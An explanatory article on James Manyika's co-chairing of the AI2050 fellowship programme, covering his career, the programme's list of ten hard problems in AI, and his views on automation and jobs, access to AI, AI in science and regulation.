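# James Manyika as co-chair of AI2050

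## The programme, its two co-chairs and Manyika's career

AI2050 is a fellowship programme that funds researchers working on problems its founders consider critical to ensuring that society benefits from artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and his wife Wendy fund the programme, and their philanthropy Schmidt Sciences runs it. Eric Schmidt conceived it with James Manyika, a computer scientist who spent most of his career at the consultancy McKinsey and is now a senior vice president at Google. They have co-chaired AI2050 since its launch in February 2022. Manyika's clearest individual contribution is compiling the list of ten hard problems that guides its awards.

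### Launch and funding

The Schmidts launched AI2050 through Schmidt Futures, an earlier philanthropic organisation of theirs, committing $125 million over five years, to early 2027. The stated aim was to back exceptional researchers working on the opportunities and "hard problems" that will decide how much society benefits from AI. The grants were mainly for ambitious research, often across disciplines, that is usually hard to fund. In the announcement, Manyika set out the programme's motivating question: if it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, what happened?

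Schmidt Futures named five fellows on the same day: the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Percy Liang, both at Stanford; Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory; Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley; and John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The inclusion of an economist and a philosopher fits the programme's aim, which concerns society as much as technology.

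AI2050 was the third AI venture the Schmidts had started in under six months. In October 2021 they had formed the Special Competitive Studies Project, which makes recommendations on American competitiveness and national security, and in December they had set up a programme at Yale on AI and national power. Both deal with the standing of the United States. AI2050 had a wider brief from the start, and Schmidt Futures said its fellows would come from Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America as well.

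AI2050 has since moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Eric Schmidt*, a biography on the AI2050 website, the couple founded the first in 2017 and the second in 2024. In Schmidt Sciences' announcement at the time, the Schmidts put the computer scientist Stuart Feldman in charge and described the organisation as a charity that "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures. Its five areas are AI and advanced computing, astrophysics, biosciences, climate and a cross-science programme. AI2050 kept the same co-chairs, and Schmidt Sciences still describes it, in almost the same words as the 2022 release, as an initiative that Eric Schmidt and Manyika conceived and co-chair.

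### What each co-chair contributed

Schmidt Futures gave the two men joint credit for the idea and never said who thought of what, but it named a separate inspiration for each. Schmidt's was *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book he wrote with the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Manyika's was an issue on AI and society that he was editing for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, when AI2050 began. It was due out two months later.

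Schmidt and his wife fund the programme, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Manyika contributed money. He had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures, the family's philanthropy, since 2019, when he was still at McKinsey, so he and Schmidt had worked together for about three years before the launch. Neither organisation has said whether the co-chair's post is also unpaid.

Manyika's contribution was to the content. In *Former Google CEO commits $125M to launch AI initiative*, Fox Business reported on the day of the launch that he had compiled the working list of hard problems. "Compiled" seems the right word, since Schmidt Futures said that the list drew on earlier work in AI and on many conversations with other experts. He also influenced, at least indirectly, the choice of advisers. Schmidt Futures planned an expert group to support AI2050, and its first invitees included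 people who had collaborated on the list and contributors to the *Daedalus* issue, which Manyika was editing. Much of that group would therefore have come from his own circle. The programme's team page today shows no such group.

Manyika's emailed comments to Fox Business suggest what he wanted the money to achieve. He wrote of developing "more capable and more general AI that is safe and earns public trust", and of keeping AI systems aligned with the way humans designed them. Alignment usually means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want or value. The most general AI would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is at least as capable as humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Manyika's list of things to get right included bias, toxic outputs and goal misspecification, where designers give a system an objective that differs from what they meant. It also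 included "provably beneficial systems" and "human compatibility", both terms used by Stuart Russell, one of the first five fellows.

Manyika said in December 2024 at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, that he did not think the field was "anywhere close" to losing human control over AI. He added that even a tiny chance, such as 0.0001%, would be reason enough to work on the problem now. This reasoning supports funding alignment research even if catastrophe is unlikely, and it is consistent with AI2050's aim of pursuing the benefits of AI while reducing its risks.

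### Who runs the programme

Schmidt Sciences has not publicly described what a co-chair does, so it is unknown how much time Manyika gives to AI2050, whether he reads nominations, and whether he or Schmidt can approve or block an award.

Staff do the daily work. On the programme's team page, Schmidt Sciences lists Mark Greaves as executive director, Megan Wilmot as manager of delivery and grantee affairs, Ryan Gajarawala as an associate and Mike Belinsky as an adviser. Wendy Schmidt is listed there as a founder of Schmidt Sciences, not as a third chair. In the Schmidt Sciences job advertisement *Associate, AI2050*, the new associate was to report to the director of the organisation's AI and Advanced Computing Institute and help the team there manage the fellowship. Eric Schmidt and Manyika appear in the advertisement as co-chairs, with no part in the reporting line.

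This evidence does not show whether Manyika settles the programme's direction and takes a close interest in who gets funded, or lends his name and attends a few meetings a year. The safe reading is that he helped to design AI2050 and co-chairs it, while Greaves and the staff run it.

### From neural networks to McKinsey

Manyika first worked on AI as an undergraduate in electrical engineering at the University of Zimbabwe. He wrote his thesis on training an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. A visiting postdoctoral researcher from Canada, who had worked in the circle of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, suggested the topic. The thesis became Manyika's first published paper, in 1993, he recalled in a May 2026 interview with Platformer, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about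 AI*.

He went on to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and earned a doctorate in AI and robotics, along with degrees in mathematics and computer science. McKinsey's *James Manyika*, a profile from about the time he left the firm, also lists a research fellowship at Balliol College, a visiting scientist position at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and an early book on AI and robotics. This training matters for his part in AI2050 because someone compiling a list of hard problems in AI needs to follow both the technical work and the policy debate.

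Manyika then left research for business. He spent more than 25 years at McKinsey, according to *James Manyika*, a biography from the Broad Institute, the biomedical research centre on whose board he sits. He advised the heads of large technology companies, served on McKinsey's own board, and for 13 years led its economics research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI). MGI's reports under him covered productivity, globalisation and inequality, and the best known estimated how automation would affect jobs. He has no degree in economics, but it became his second field through his work at MGI. In the Platformer interview he spoke of "the labor economist part of me" as distinct from the AI researcher and more cautious about how fast the economy will change.

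By early 2022, according to McKinsey's profile of him, Manyika also sat on the boards of the Hewlett, MacArthur and Markle foundations, and on the steering committee of the 100-year study of AI, a long-running academic review of the field. Few people could have offered Schmidt a doctorate in AI, a career in economic research and experience on the boards of grant-making foundations.

President Obama made Manyika vice chair of the White House's Global Development Council, where he served from 2012 to 2017, and two commerce secretaries appointed him to boards on the digital economy and innovation. After AI2050 began, he took up two posts that dealt with AI itself. He was vice chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the US president, and he co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI with Carme Artigas, then Spain's digital minister. He told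 the Chatham House audience that the UN body had 39 members from 33 countries and had to consult every member state.

Manyika no longer holds either of these posts. Schmidt Sciences' *James Manyika*, the biography on the AI2050 website, still describes his US committee role in the present tense, but ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a 2026 biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists both roles as past. It also lists him as a member of a newer commission under the agency's AI for Good programme.

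### Google

Manyika joined Google at the start of 2022, weeks before AI2050 launched, in a post the company had just created for him. He became its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and helping to shape Google's views on AI, the future of work and sustainability, according to Engadget's *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society*. He has therefore worked at Google throughout his time as co-chair of AI2050.

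The two co-chairs never held posts at Google at the same time. Schmidt was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2018 and a technical adviser until 2020, before Manyika joined. The launch release from Schmidt Futures did not mention either man's connection to Google and introduced Manyika by his unpaid advisory role. Fox Business, reporting the same day, called him Google's head of technology and society.

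Manyika's job grew in April 2023, when Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Google announced that Google Research, its other large research organisation, would stay separate and report to Manyika, who already led the technology and society teams. Google Research works on subjects including algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. By April 2024 he also oversaw Google Labs, where the company tries out new AI products. *Building for our AI future*, a message to Google staff from that month, lists Yossi Matias as the head of Google Research, reporting to Manyika.

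When AI2050 began, Manyika's job at Google was to think about technology's effects on society and advise the company on them. Since 2023 he has also been responsible for a large part of Google's own research. Government relations are a smaller part of his work than outsiders sometimes assume. When his interviewer at Chatham House described him as Google's link to governments, he corrected her, saying that a colleague led public affairs and that he only dabbled in it.

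Google reorganised its AI leadership again in August 2026, but Manyika's post did not change. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff on 5 August that Demis Hassabis would give up the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took over. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company called Discovery Loop and that three other senior researchers went with him. The main difference for Manyika is probably in whom he works with, since Pichai described him and Hassabis in 2024 as close collaborators.

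His present title is senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society, according to Google's *Featured authors*, a blog page that already lists Hassabis's new position. *James Manyika* (Nuwer, 2026), a *Scientific American* interview, gave the same title in June, before the reorganisation, as did *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) on 22 September. Some biographies call him a president instead. The one on the AI2050 website gives both titles, describing him as a senior vice president of the company whose role is "President for Research, Technology & Society".

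## The 2050 question and the list of ten hard problems

### From a conference panel to a programme

The question behind AI2050 began with Stuart Russell. Manyika (2022) recalled in *Getting AI Right*, his introduction to the *Daedalus* issue on AI and society, that Russell had posed a thought experiment to a panel he hosted at an AI conference a few years earlier. Manyika had forgotten his own answer and Russell's exact wording, but had come to express the question like this: It is 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society, and people generally acknowledge that it has. What happened?

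AI2050's version leaves out the phrase about general acknowledgement and adds a second question, about which problems people solved and which opportunities they realised to get there. Schmidt Futures used this version at the launch, and Schmidt Sciences still uses it. The omission matters a little because Manyika's own version makes public opinion part of the test, so an AI that did great good but that most people resented would not pass.

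Before posing the thought experiment in the essay, Manyika asked whether AI is worth it. If it is not, he wrote, the logical response might be to stop developing it, but he thought this hardly realistic given the money and strategic advantage at stake, the competition between companies and countries, and how useful AI already was. His own answer was "a conditional yes", provided people get the hard issues right, and he used the 2050 question to identify those issues. He added that too much talent and money was going to commercial applications and too little to everything else that has to go well. AI2050 is an obvious response to that complaint, and a note to the essay refers readers to the programme's list.

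According to the note, Manyika consulted the list on 17 February 2022, so it was public almost two months before the essay came out on 13 April, although the essay seems to provide the basis for the list. Since he had been working on the *Daedalus* issue in 2020 and 2021, the two projects probably developed at the same time.

### The ten problems

In *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, Manyika describes each of the ten problems as something people will have solved by 2050, and sorts them into four groups.

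| Group | Problem | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific and technical limits that hold back more powerful and useful AI, including AGI | Causal reasoning, generating new knowledge, using fewer resources |
| Capabilities | 2. Fix the shortcomings that cause harm or cost AI the public's trust | Bias, toxic or false output, privacy, security |
| Capabilities | 3. Keep increasingly powerful AI, and eventually AGI, safe, under control and aligned with people | Misspecified or drifting goals, self-improving systems, catastrophic risks |
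| Impact | 4. Use AI to make a game-changing contribution to at least one of humanity's greatest challenges | Health, climate, mathematics, space exploration |
| Impact | 5. Deal with the economic challenges and opportunities that AI creates | The future of work, competition, intellectual property |
| Impact | 6. Give more countries, organisations and people access to AI and a part in developing it | Research resources, fair access to the benefits |
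| Responsibility | 7. Research and deploy AI responsibly across different uses and cultures | Publication, open-source release, testing |
| Responsibility | 8. Manage misuse, and rivalry between countries and companies | Autonomous weapons, races that sacrifice safety, verifiable treaties |
| Co-evolve | 9. Adapt governments and other institutions so that they keep up with AI | Regulation, education, leaders' understanding of AI |
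| Co-evolve | 10. Work out what it means to be human in the age of AI | Meaning and purpose, a world without economic striving |

Manyika's *Daedalus* introduction ends with four sets of challenges that match these groups, in the same order. They cover how to build AI that is powerful but also safe and trusted (Capabilities), how to direct it to the uses that help humanity most and make sure that everyone gains (Impact), how to develop, use and govern it responsibly (Responsibility), and how societies and people's sense of themselves will have to change (Co-evolve). The main difference is alignment, which is a separate problem on the working list. The essay discusses it at some length but leaves it out of the closing summary, where the nearest word is "safe".

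Manyika uses "solve" loosely, to mean solving a problem outright, making "dramatic advances" on it, or making enough progress to stay well ahead of it as AI and the ways people use and misuse it change. Staying ahead is a sensible standard for problems like cybersecurity, where attackers keep adapting. But it also makes failure hard to establish, because the list has no measures of progress and no dates before 2050.

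In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on all ten problems, with a grant from one of the Schmidts' funds. They considered whether the problems are "wicked", a term the planning theorists Rittel and Webber coined for social problems that are unsolvable by nature, because facts and values are tangled together and no agreed test shows when the work is done. The reviewers thought problems 1 and 4 are not wicked, since researchers can test whether an AI system has a new ability or has made a discovery. Problem 3 and problems 6 to 9 depend more on values. For example, people who prefer a totalitarian state would count AI surveillance that protects the rulers as progress on problem 9. Leech and colleagues still concluded that sufficiently realistic and precise versions of the problems are not wicked, so at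 least partial solutions may be possible.

Problem 10 is the least like a research question. Manyika explains it with a passage from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people freed from "pressing economic cares" would face the permanent problem of how to use their leisure to live well. Manyika had quoted the same passage in *Daedalus*, where he added that most researchers did not think such a future was close. Keynes's own forecast gives reason for caution, because he expected working hours to fall by 80% and they have fallen by about 25% since he wrote, according to Leech and colleagues.

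### Working backwards from success

Someone answering the 2050 question starts from success and works backwards to what must have happened, so missed benefits count as failures alongside harms. If by 2050 AI had hurt nobody, but had cured no disease and reached only a few rich countries, the world would still have fallen short of what Manyika asks for. This is why problems 4, 5 and 6 belong on the list, and why economists, doctors and philosophers have as much reason to answer as engineers. A list meant only to avoid an AI disaster would be shorter, with problems 2, 3 and 8 and perhaps parts of 7 and 9.

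The drawback is that "we decided not to build it" can't be an answer, because Manyika describes a future in which people have built powerful AI and it has gone well. He had already set that option aside in the essay because he thought it unrealistic, not because he had shown it would be wrong. Problem 1 goes further and makes the advances needed for AGI a goal. Someone who thinks that nobody should build AGI for the next few decades could agree with most of the list and still object to its first item.

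Leech and colleagues raise a related objection. They call problems 1 and 4 "the accelerator pedal" because these are already the most researched and best funded areas of AI. Extra work on capabilities may therefore achieve less than work on the other problems. It may also do harm, since faster progress leaves society less time to prepare. This is a serious criticism of a philanthropic list, whose main justification is that it directs money to work that others neglect. It applies less to the parts of problem 4 that companies have little reason to fund.

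The question also doesn't help set priorities, because it imagines a future in which everything went well and nobody had to choose between problems. Manyika does not rank the ten problems either, though they can conflict in practice. Releasing AI models openly helps with problem 6 because it lets poorer users catch up. But it also makes problems 7 and 8 harder because, as Leech and colleagues point out, people can use such models to compile dossiers on individuals or get instructions for making weapons.

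The 2050 question also does not separate losses that people can recover from and losses they cannot. If AI's contribution to curing a disease comes ten years late, many people who could have lived will die, but the cure still arrives. If people permanently lose control of AI, there may be no second attempt. Both outcomes count as things that did not go right. Manyika appears to give extreme outcomes extra weight, since he told the Chatham House audience that even a tiny chance of losing control justified work on it. He did not include that weighting in the list.

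Manyika also leaves the word "beneficial" undefined. He did address who should benefit, writing in *Daedalus* that AI should help all people and that "the all is all-important", because otherwise the gains could go to the few people, companies and countries that lead in AI. That leaves open what counts as a benefit. John Tasioulas argued in the same issue that designing AI to fit human preferences does not settle what those preferences should be. The 2050 question is framed as if this were settled, although Problem 10 leaves room to debate it.

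The question seems better suited to listing problems than to dividing money among them. It brings in subjects that a list of risks would miss, but AI2050 still needs another way to decide what to fund first.

### Schmidt, Manyika and the experts

Besides the conversations with experts, Manyika's list draws on research and initiatives that he and Schmidt had both been involved in. Leech and colleagues credit the original list to both men in their acknowledgements. Nobody has published an account of who proposed which item, so items can only be attributed by how closely they match what someone had written.

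Schmidt's influence is clearest in problem 8, which includes verifiable treaties, autonomous weapons and the danger of racing at the expense of safety. His essay for the *Daedalus* issue was about AI, great-power competition and national security. Manyika described it as a stark account of the risks to international stability. In it, Schmidt called for countries to explore shared limits and treaties on AI, even with rivals, and for confidence-building measures where treaties were out of reach. Schmidt had also led the US National Security Commission on AI from 2018 to 2021, and Leech and colleagues quote his book *The Age of AI* when they introduce problem 8.

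Struntz (2022), in *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*, asked Manyika for the one or two things that people most need to get right. He chose building AI that is safe and can earn public trust, and directing it to where it can contribute most, with good results for jobs, wages and opportunities. Neither is about rivalry between states, but he already knew that subject, having co-written a 2019 report on innovation and national security for a Council on Foreign Relations task force. Schmidt is therefore the likeliest main source of problem 8, but probably not the only one.

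Two other items may owe something to Schmidt. Problem 5 mentions network effects, and he wrote in the *Daedalus* essay that AI tends to consolidate around the companies and countries that lead in it. Problem 10 resembles his statement in Schmidt Futures' launch announcement that AI "will cause us to rethink what it means to be human". This second link is weak, because Manyika had made the same subject one of the three guiding questions of his introduction.

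The experts' influence shows in the list's vocabulary. Problem 3 lists, as an example, "challenges of normativity and plasticity", a phrase that is hard to follow without the *Daedalus* introduction, where Manyika discusses Russell and the philosopher Iason Gabriel. The two challenges are deciding which values an AI system should follow and accounting for changes in people's preferences. Problem 1 includes multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems or people interact. Kobi Gal and Barbara Grosz had contributed an essay on them. Problem 10 includes "humanistic ethics", a phrase from the title of Tasioulas's essay.

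Manyika also had older lists to work from. He traces the practice to 1988, when the computer scientist Raj Reddy set out what was probably the first list of grand challenges for AI. More directly, he cites research priorities that Russell and two co-authors published in 2015, after Manyika had helped to draw them up at a Future of Life Institute conference. He also cites the 2021 report of the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which suggested that the most inspiring challenge might be to build machines that cooperate with people and respect their complex, changing values. According to the report, computer scientists could not do this without social scientists and humanists. AI2050's mixture of disciplines follows the same reasoning.

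The working list, however, goes beyond the *Daedalus* issue. It includes four subjects that Manyika told Struntz had received too little space there: AI's role in scientific research, the governance of AI itself, countries that are not at the forefront, and the possibility of AGI.

### Revisions since 2022

Schmidt Futures promised at the launch to update the list often, and Manyika describes it as neither final nor fixed. In August 2026, the page still gave June 2023 as the date of its last update.

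The 2022 original covered much the same ground as the current list, which suggests that the 2023 revision was light. Arab News' *Ex-Google Eric Schmidt launches $125m fund to back AI research* (2022) described the original as including bias, harm and misuse, geopolitical conflict and AI's scientific limits. Leech and colleagues, whose review covers research up to January 2023, must have started from this first version, and their headings cover the same ten subjects in the same order as the current list. Their heading for problem 1 doesn't mention AGI, while the current one does, and their problem 6 is about "democratizing" access, a word the current list doesn't use. They adapted Manyika's wording, so these differences only hint at what changed.

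Manyika made a bigger change outside AI2050 in 2024, when he reduced the ten problems to five in *Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment*. It is the last of 12 essays on AI and democracy in the Digitalist Papers, a collection led by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) summarised the five problems on his blog. Four are essentially the headings of the four groups: more capable and trustworthy AI, benefits for all, responsible development and governance, and the co-evolution of society. The fifth is alignment with increasingly powerful AI. So Manyika merged nine problems into their groups and kept only problem 3 separate. That suggests he had come to see alignment as more than one part of making AI capable. He also looked further ahead, to "superintelligent capabilities", whereas the working list stops at AGI.

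In the essay, Manyika also gives markers of progress for each problem, which AI2050 has not added to its working list. One is that AI that assists workers has a bigger effect than AI that displaces them, and another is that training and using AI takes orders of magnitude fewer resources. For alignment, he wants monitoring, incident reporting and protocols agreed in advance in case superintelligence emerges. For co-evolution, he hopes for a celebrated genre of AI-enabled art with its own museum-like institutions. Some markers are measurable and others are matters of taste, but together they would make it easier to judge whether people are solving the problems. Manyika called his selection possibly "idiosyncratic" and invited readers to argue for their own.

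Problem 1 shows how the list has dated without updates. Its examples of what AI still has to achieve include generating new knowledge and producing novel scientific conjectures and theories, which was reasonable in June 2023. *A proposed public registry* (2026), from MICDE, a computational research institute at the University of Michigan, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-assisted breakthrough on the planar unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A separate project resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

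The solution to an open mathematical problem is new knowledge, and Manyika counts "dramatic advances" as solving. But Erdős posed these problems, and solving them does not require the ability to come up with good conjectures or theories. Manyika is still interested in the subject and wrote the introduction to a new *Daedalus* issue on AI and scientific discovery (Manyika, 2026). An updated problem 1 could drop new knowledge from its examples, at least for mathematics, and keep new theories.

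## How the list compares with Manyika's writing on work, access and science

### Why automating tasks is not the same as automating jobs

Manyika's best-known research at MGI was about work, which appears on the list as "future of work" in problem 5. In 2017 he co-wrote two MGI reports on automation, *A Future That Works* and *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*. The researchers split about 800 occupations that the US government tracks into more than 2,000 tasks, such as analysing data or talking to customers, and judged which tasks machines could do. They counted an occupation as fully automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks.

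MGI estimated that existing technology could in principle automate about half of the work people are paid to do, but fewer than 5% of occupations completely. In about 60% of occupations, machines could do at least 30% of the work. MGI therefore expected automation to change many more jobs than it eliminated.

In May 2026, Casey Newton, Platformer's interviewer, attributed a figure of 10% to MGI, which is at least twice the figure in the report. Manyika gave a similar figure in the Future of Life Institute's *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*, a podcast from his years at MGI, where he said that "at most 10%" of occupations would have nearly all their tasks automatable over about two decades. In May 2026 he used a third measure, saying that under 10% of occupations have 90% of their tasks automatable. These figures use different thresholds and periods, so they can't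 confirm Newton's suggestion that the share of automatable occupations has stayed the same for ten years.

MGI has raised its estimate since Manyika left. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that MGI now thinks AI and robots could in theory automate 57% of US work hours and puts about 40% of jobs in highly automatable categories. MGI added that this was not a forecast of job losses.

Machines could do half of all tasks and still do very few whole jobs if, for example, every job consisted of ten tasks and the tasks machines can do were spread across jobs at random.

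| Share of all tasks that machines can do | Jobs with all ten tasks automatable | Jobs with at least nine automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% |

Similar tasks tend to occur in the same jobs rather than being spread at random, so the true figures will differ. But the calculation supports Manyika's point when machines can do about half of all tasks. It also shows that the point may not hold for long, because the number of automatable jobs can stay low for years while AI improves and then rise quickly.

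Manyika also argues that many tasks are linked, so the slowest one limits how fast the whole job gets done. An insurance clerk who spends 30 minutes reading each claim and 30 minutes discussing it with the customer can handle eight claims in an eight-hour day. If AI does the reading instantly, the clerk can handle 16. Each claim still needs half an hour of conversation, so the occupation survives although AI has taken over half of its tasks, and better reading software would not raise the number above 16.

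Half of the clerks may still lose their jobs, since the insurer needs only half as many for the same number of claims. What happens to them depends on demand. Manyika told Newton that people want far more software than programmers have been able to write, while demand for some other kinds of work is limited. His favourite example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the counting of money, but by his account the number of American tellers grew from the early 1970s until about 2006, when the growth stopped, because banks opened so many more branches. Workers may therefore lose their jobs even though few occupations can be fully automated.

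### The bet against mass job loss

In the Platformer interview, Manyika said that some jobs will decline, some will grow and most will change, as he had concluded almost a decade earlier. He said economists disagree about the proportions, but the ones he knows estimate that AI could fully automate between 2% and 10% of jobs over the next decade. He recalled predictions, made two years earlier, that half of all jobs would be gone by the time of the interview, and offered to bet against anyone who makes the same prediction for the next two years.

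Newton had asked Manyika about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, but neither has made the forecast that Manyika offered to bet against. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Entry-level office jobs are a small part of all employment, so Manyika could win even if Amodei is right. Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months. Newton described this as all white-collar work becoming automatable, but Suleyman was talking about tasks, and Manyika's own research shows why a forecast about tasks can't be treated as one about jobs.

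Manyika thought the evidence so far showed that "not much has happened yet" to productivity or employment. He discussed *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson (one of AI2050's first five fellows) and two Stanford colleagues. Using American payroll records, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Manyika objected that the sharp declines began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and perhaps a year before many companies used it. He attributed most of the fall to monetary policy and the after-effects of the pandemic.

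The timing is a good reason to doubt that AI started the decline. But rising interest rates are a weaker explanation of the whole result, because Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same companies, and a rate rise that hurts a company should affect its less exposed staff too. In March 2026 economists at Anthropic, Amodei's own company, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. So far the evidence favours Manyika on total employment, but gives some support to Amodei's concern about people starting their careers.

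Manyika may have understated how quickly AI is improving. He said that AI can now do some tasks for "up to four-plus hours" with reasonably predictable results, compared with a minute or less in 2017. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person, not how long the AI runs. Early in 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person more than ten hours. For an 80% success rate, the task length fell to roughly an hour, so Manyika's figure was low or high depending on what he meant by predictable. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

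This matters more for his ten-year view than for his two-year bet. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Manyika and David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, expected AI to remain incapable of widespread full automation for another decade. They argued that automating a job badly is not a useful first step towards automating it completely, so developers should build AI to work with doctors, teachers, lawyers and builders. That is sensible advice while AI is unreliable, but employers will have less reason to follow it if AI becomes reliable sooner than Manyika and Autor expect.

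### Wages, retraining and life without work

Manyika worries most about how people will move from one job to another. He told Newton that the "China shock", the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports, affected about 4 million jobs, a modest number for the US economy, but devastated the people and places concerned. He thinks governments did far too little to help them. He wants more training and support for people who have to change jobs, and he mentioned wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

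His concern about pay dates from his time at MGI. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that AI can raise or lower the wages of people who keep their jobs. A radiologist whose software reads scans can spend more time on other skilled work and may earn more. But if AI takes over the difficult part of a job, many more people can do what is left, and the pay may fall. He also pointed out that many jobs likely to grow, such as care work, are hard to automate but badly paid.

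Problem 5 is much less specific. Its examples include economic inclusion, intellectual property and competition, but not wages, retraining or help for people who lose their jobs. Education appears under problem 9. Manyika's interviews are a better guide than his list to what he thinks is most urgent about AI and work.

Problem 10, on what it means to be human, is closer to what Manyika said on the podcast, where he asked what people would do if AGI could do all the work. He didn't know, and wondered whether they would explore the universe or make things, as in *Star Trek*. He liked the idea of a universal basic income because it recognises that many people do not earn enough to live on, but he thought it would not replace the purpose and company that work provides.

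### Access and missed use

Problem 6 is to widen access to AI and participation in developing it. Manyika's most distinctive idea on the subject, which came from other people, is "missed use", the harm done by not using AI where it would help. He told Platformer that when the UN advisory body he co-chaired discussed misuse, many members, especially those from poorer countries, insisted on adding missed use. The body included it in its recommendations.

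He defends the idea by comparing AI with what people would have without it. Some American counties have ten times as many oncologists as others, he said, so an AI system that is worse than a leading hospital may still be much better than what many patients can get. This fairly answers anyone who would keep AI out of medicine until it matches the best doctors. But it can also set the standard too low, because almost any tool is better than no doctor, and a government that accepts a mediocre tool may feel less pressure to train doctors. It would be fairer to compare AI with the other things the same money could buy.

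Manyika returned to the subject in September 2026 at an event held by the news site Semafor. Capelouto reported him as saying that people in the Global South are "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than people in the West because they see its benefits differently. *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) listed some of his examples, including AI for diagnosing tuberculosis, tested in Zambia and India, and Google Translate, which now covers 300 languages. Another example, the Planetary Prediction Engine, reportedly forecast Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 83% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many outbreaks the system missed and how many false alarms it raised. Outbreaks are rare, so a system that never predicted one could also be right most of the time.

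In all these examples, people use AI that someone else built. Problem 6 also includes "participation, and agency in the development of AI", which is harder to provide. Manyika had discussed this at MGI, describing AI development as a race between the United States and China that was leaving most other countries behind. In June 2026 he told *Scientific American* that even most university and national laboratories lack the data and computing power to train AI models. He mainly proposed that they collaborate with the leading AI companies. This gives academic scientists access to better tools but leaves them dependent on the companies, so it achieves only part of problem 6.

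### AI and scientific discovery

Problem 4 is to make a game-changing contribution to at least one of humanity's greatest challenges. In *Introductory Notes*, which introduces the new *Daedalus* issue on AI and science, Manyika (2026) argued that AI is already contributing to science and that the public has barely noticed. His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and over 3.3 million scientists have used them. AlphaFold may already count as a success by the standard of problem 4.

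The introduction defines success more precisely than the list does. Manyika separated four things that AI might give science: better predictions, work on a scale that was impractical before, truly new discoveries, and new understanding. He thought most examples so far were of the first two kinds. A biologist who can look up a protein's shape saves years of laboratory work but doesn't necessarily learn why the protein folds that way. Problem 4 doesn't distinguish among the four, although a funder would probably choose different projects depending on which it wanted.

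He also included evidence that AI may narrow science. In an analysis of more than 40 million papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others and receive about five times as many citations. But as a group they study a narrower range of subjects, because AI works best where data are plentiful. If they are right, AI could help individual scientists' careers while reducing the range of research overall. Grants for neglected subjects are one possible response.

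One of the essays Manyika introduced, by Kelly Chibale, is about drug discovery in Africa. Chibale thinks AI could help African scientists develop medicines for neglected diseases and medicines suited to the continent's great genetic diversity. Without local data and infrastructure, though, AI could widen the health gaps it is meant to close. In his conclusion, Manyika similarly called for many more scientists in more places to take part and warned that discoveries have not always benefited everyone. He discussed science and access together there, although his list treats them as separate problems.

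### Regulation and existential risk

In October 2026 Manyika said that AI is too important not to regulate, and that industry, government and society share responsibility for overseeing it. Kanchwala quoted a Bloomberg interview in which Manyika said that any risk of an existential crisis has to be taken seriously. Manyika also said that "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities."

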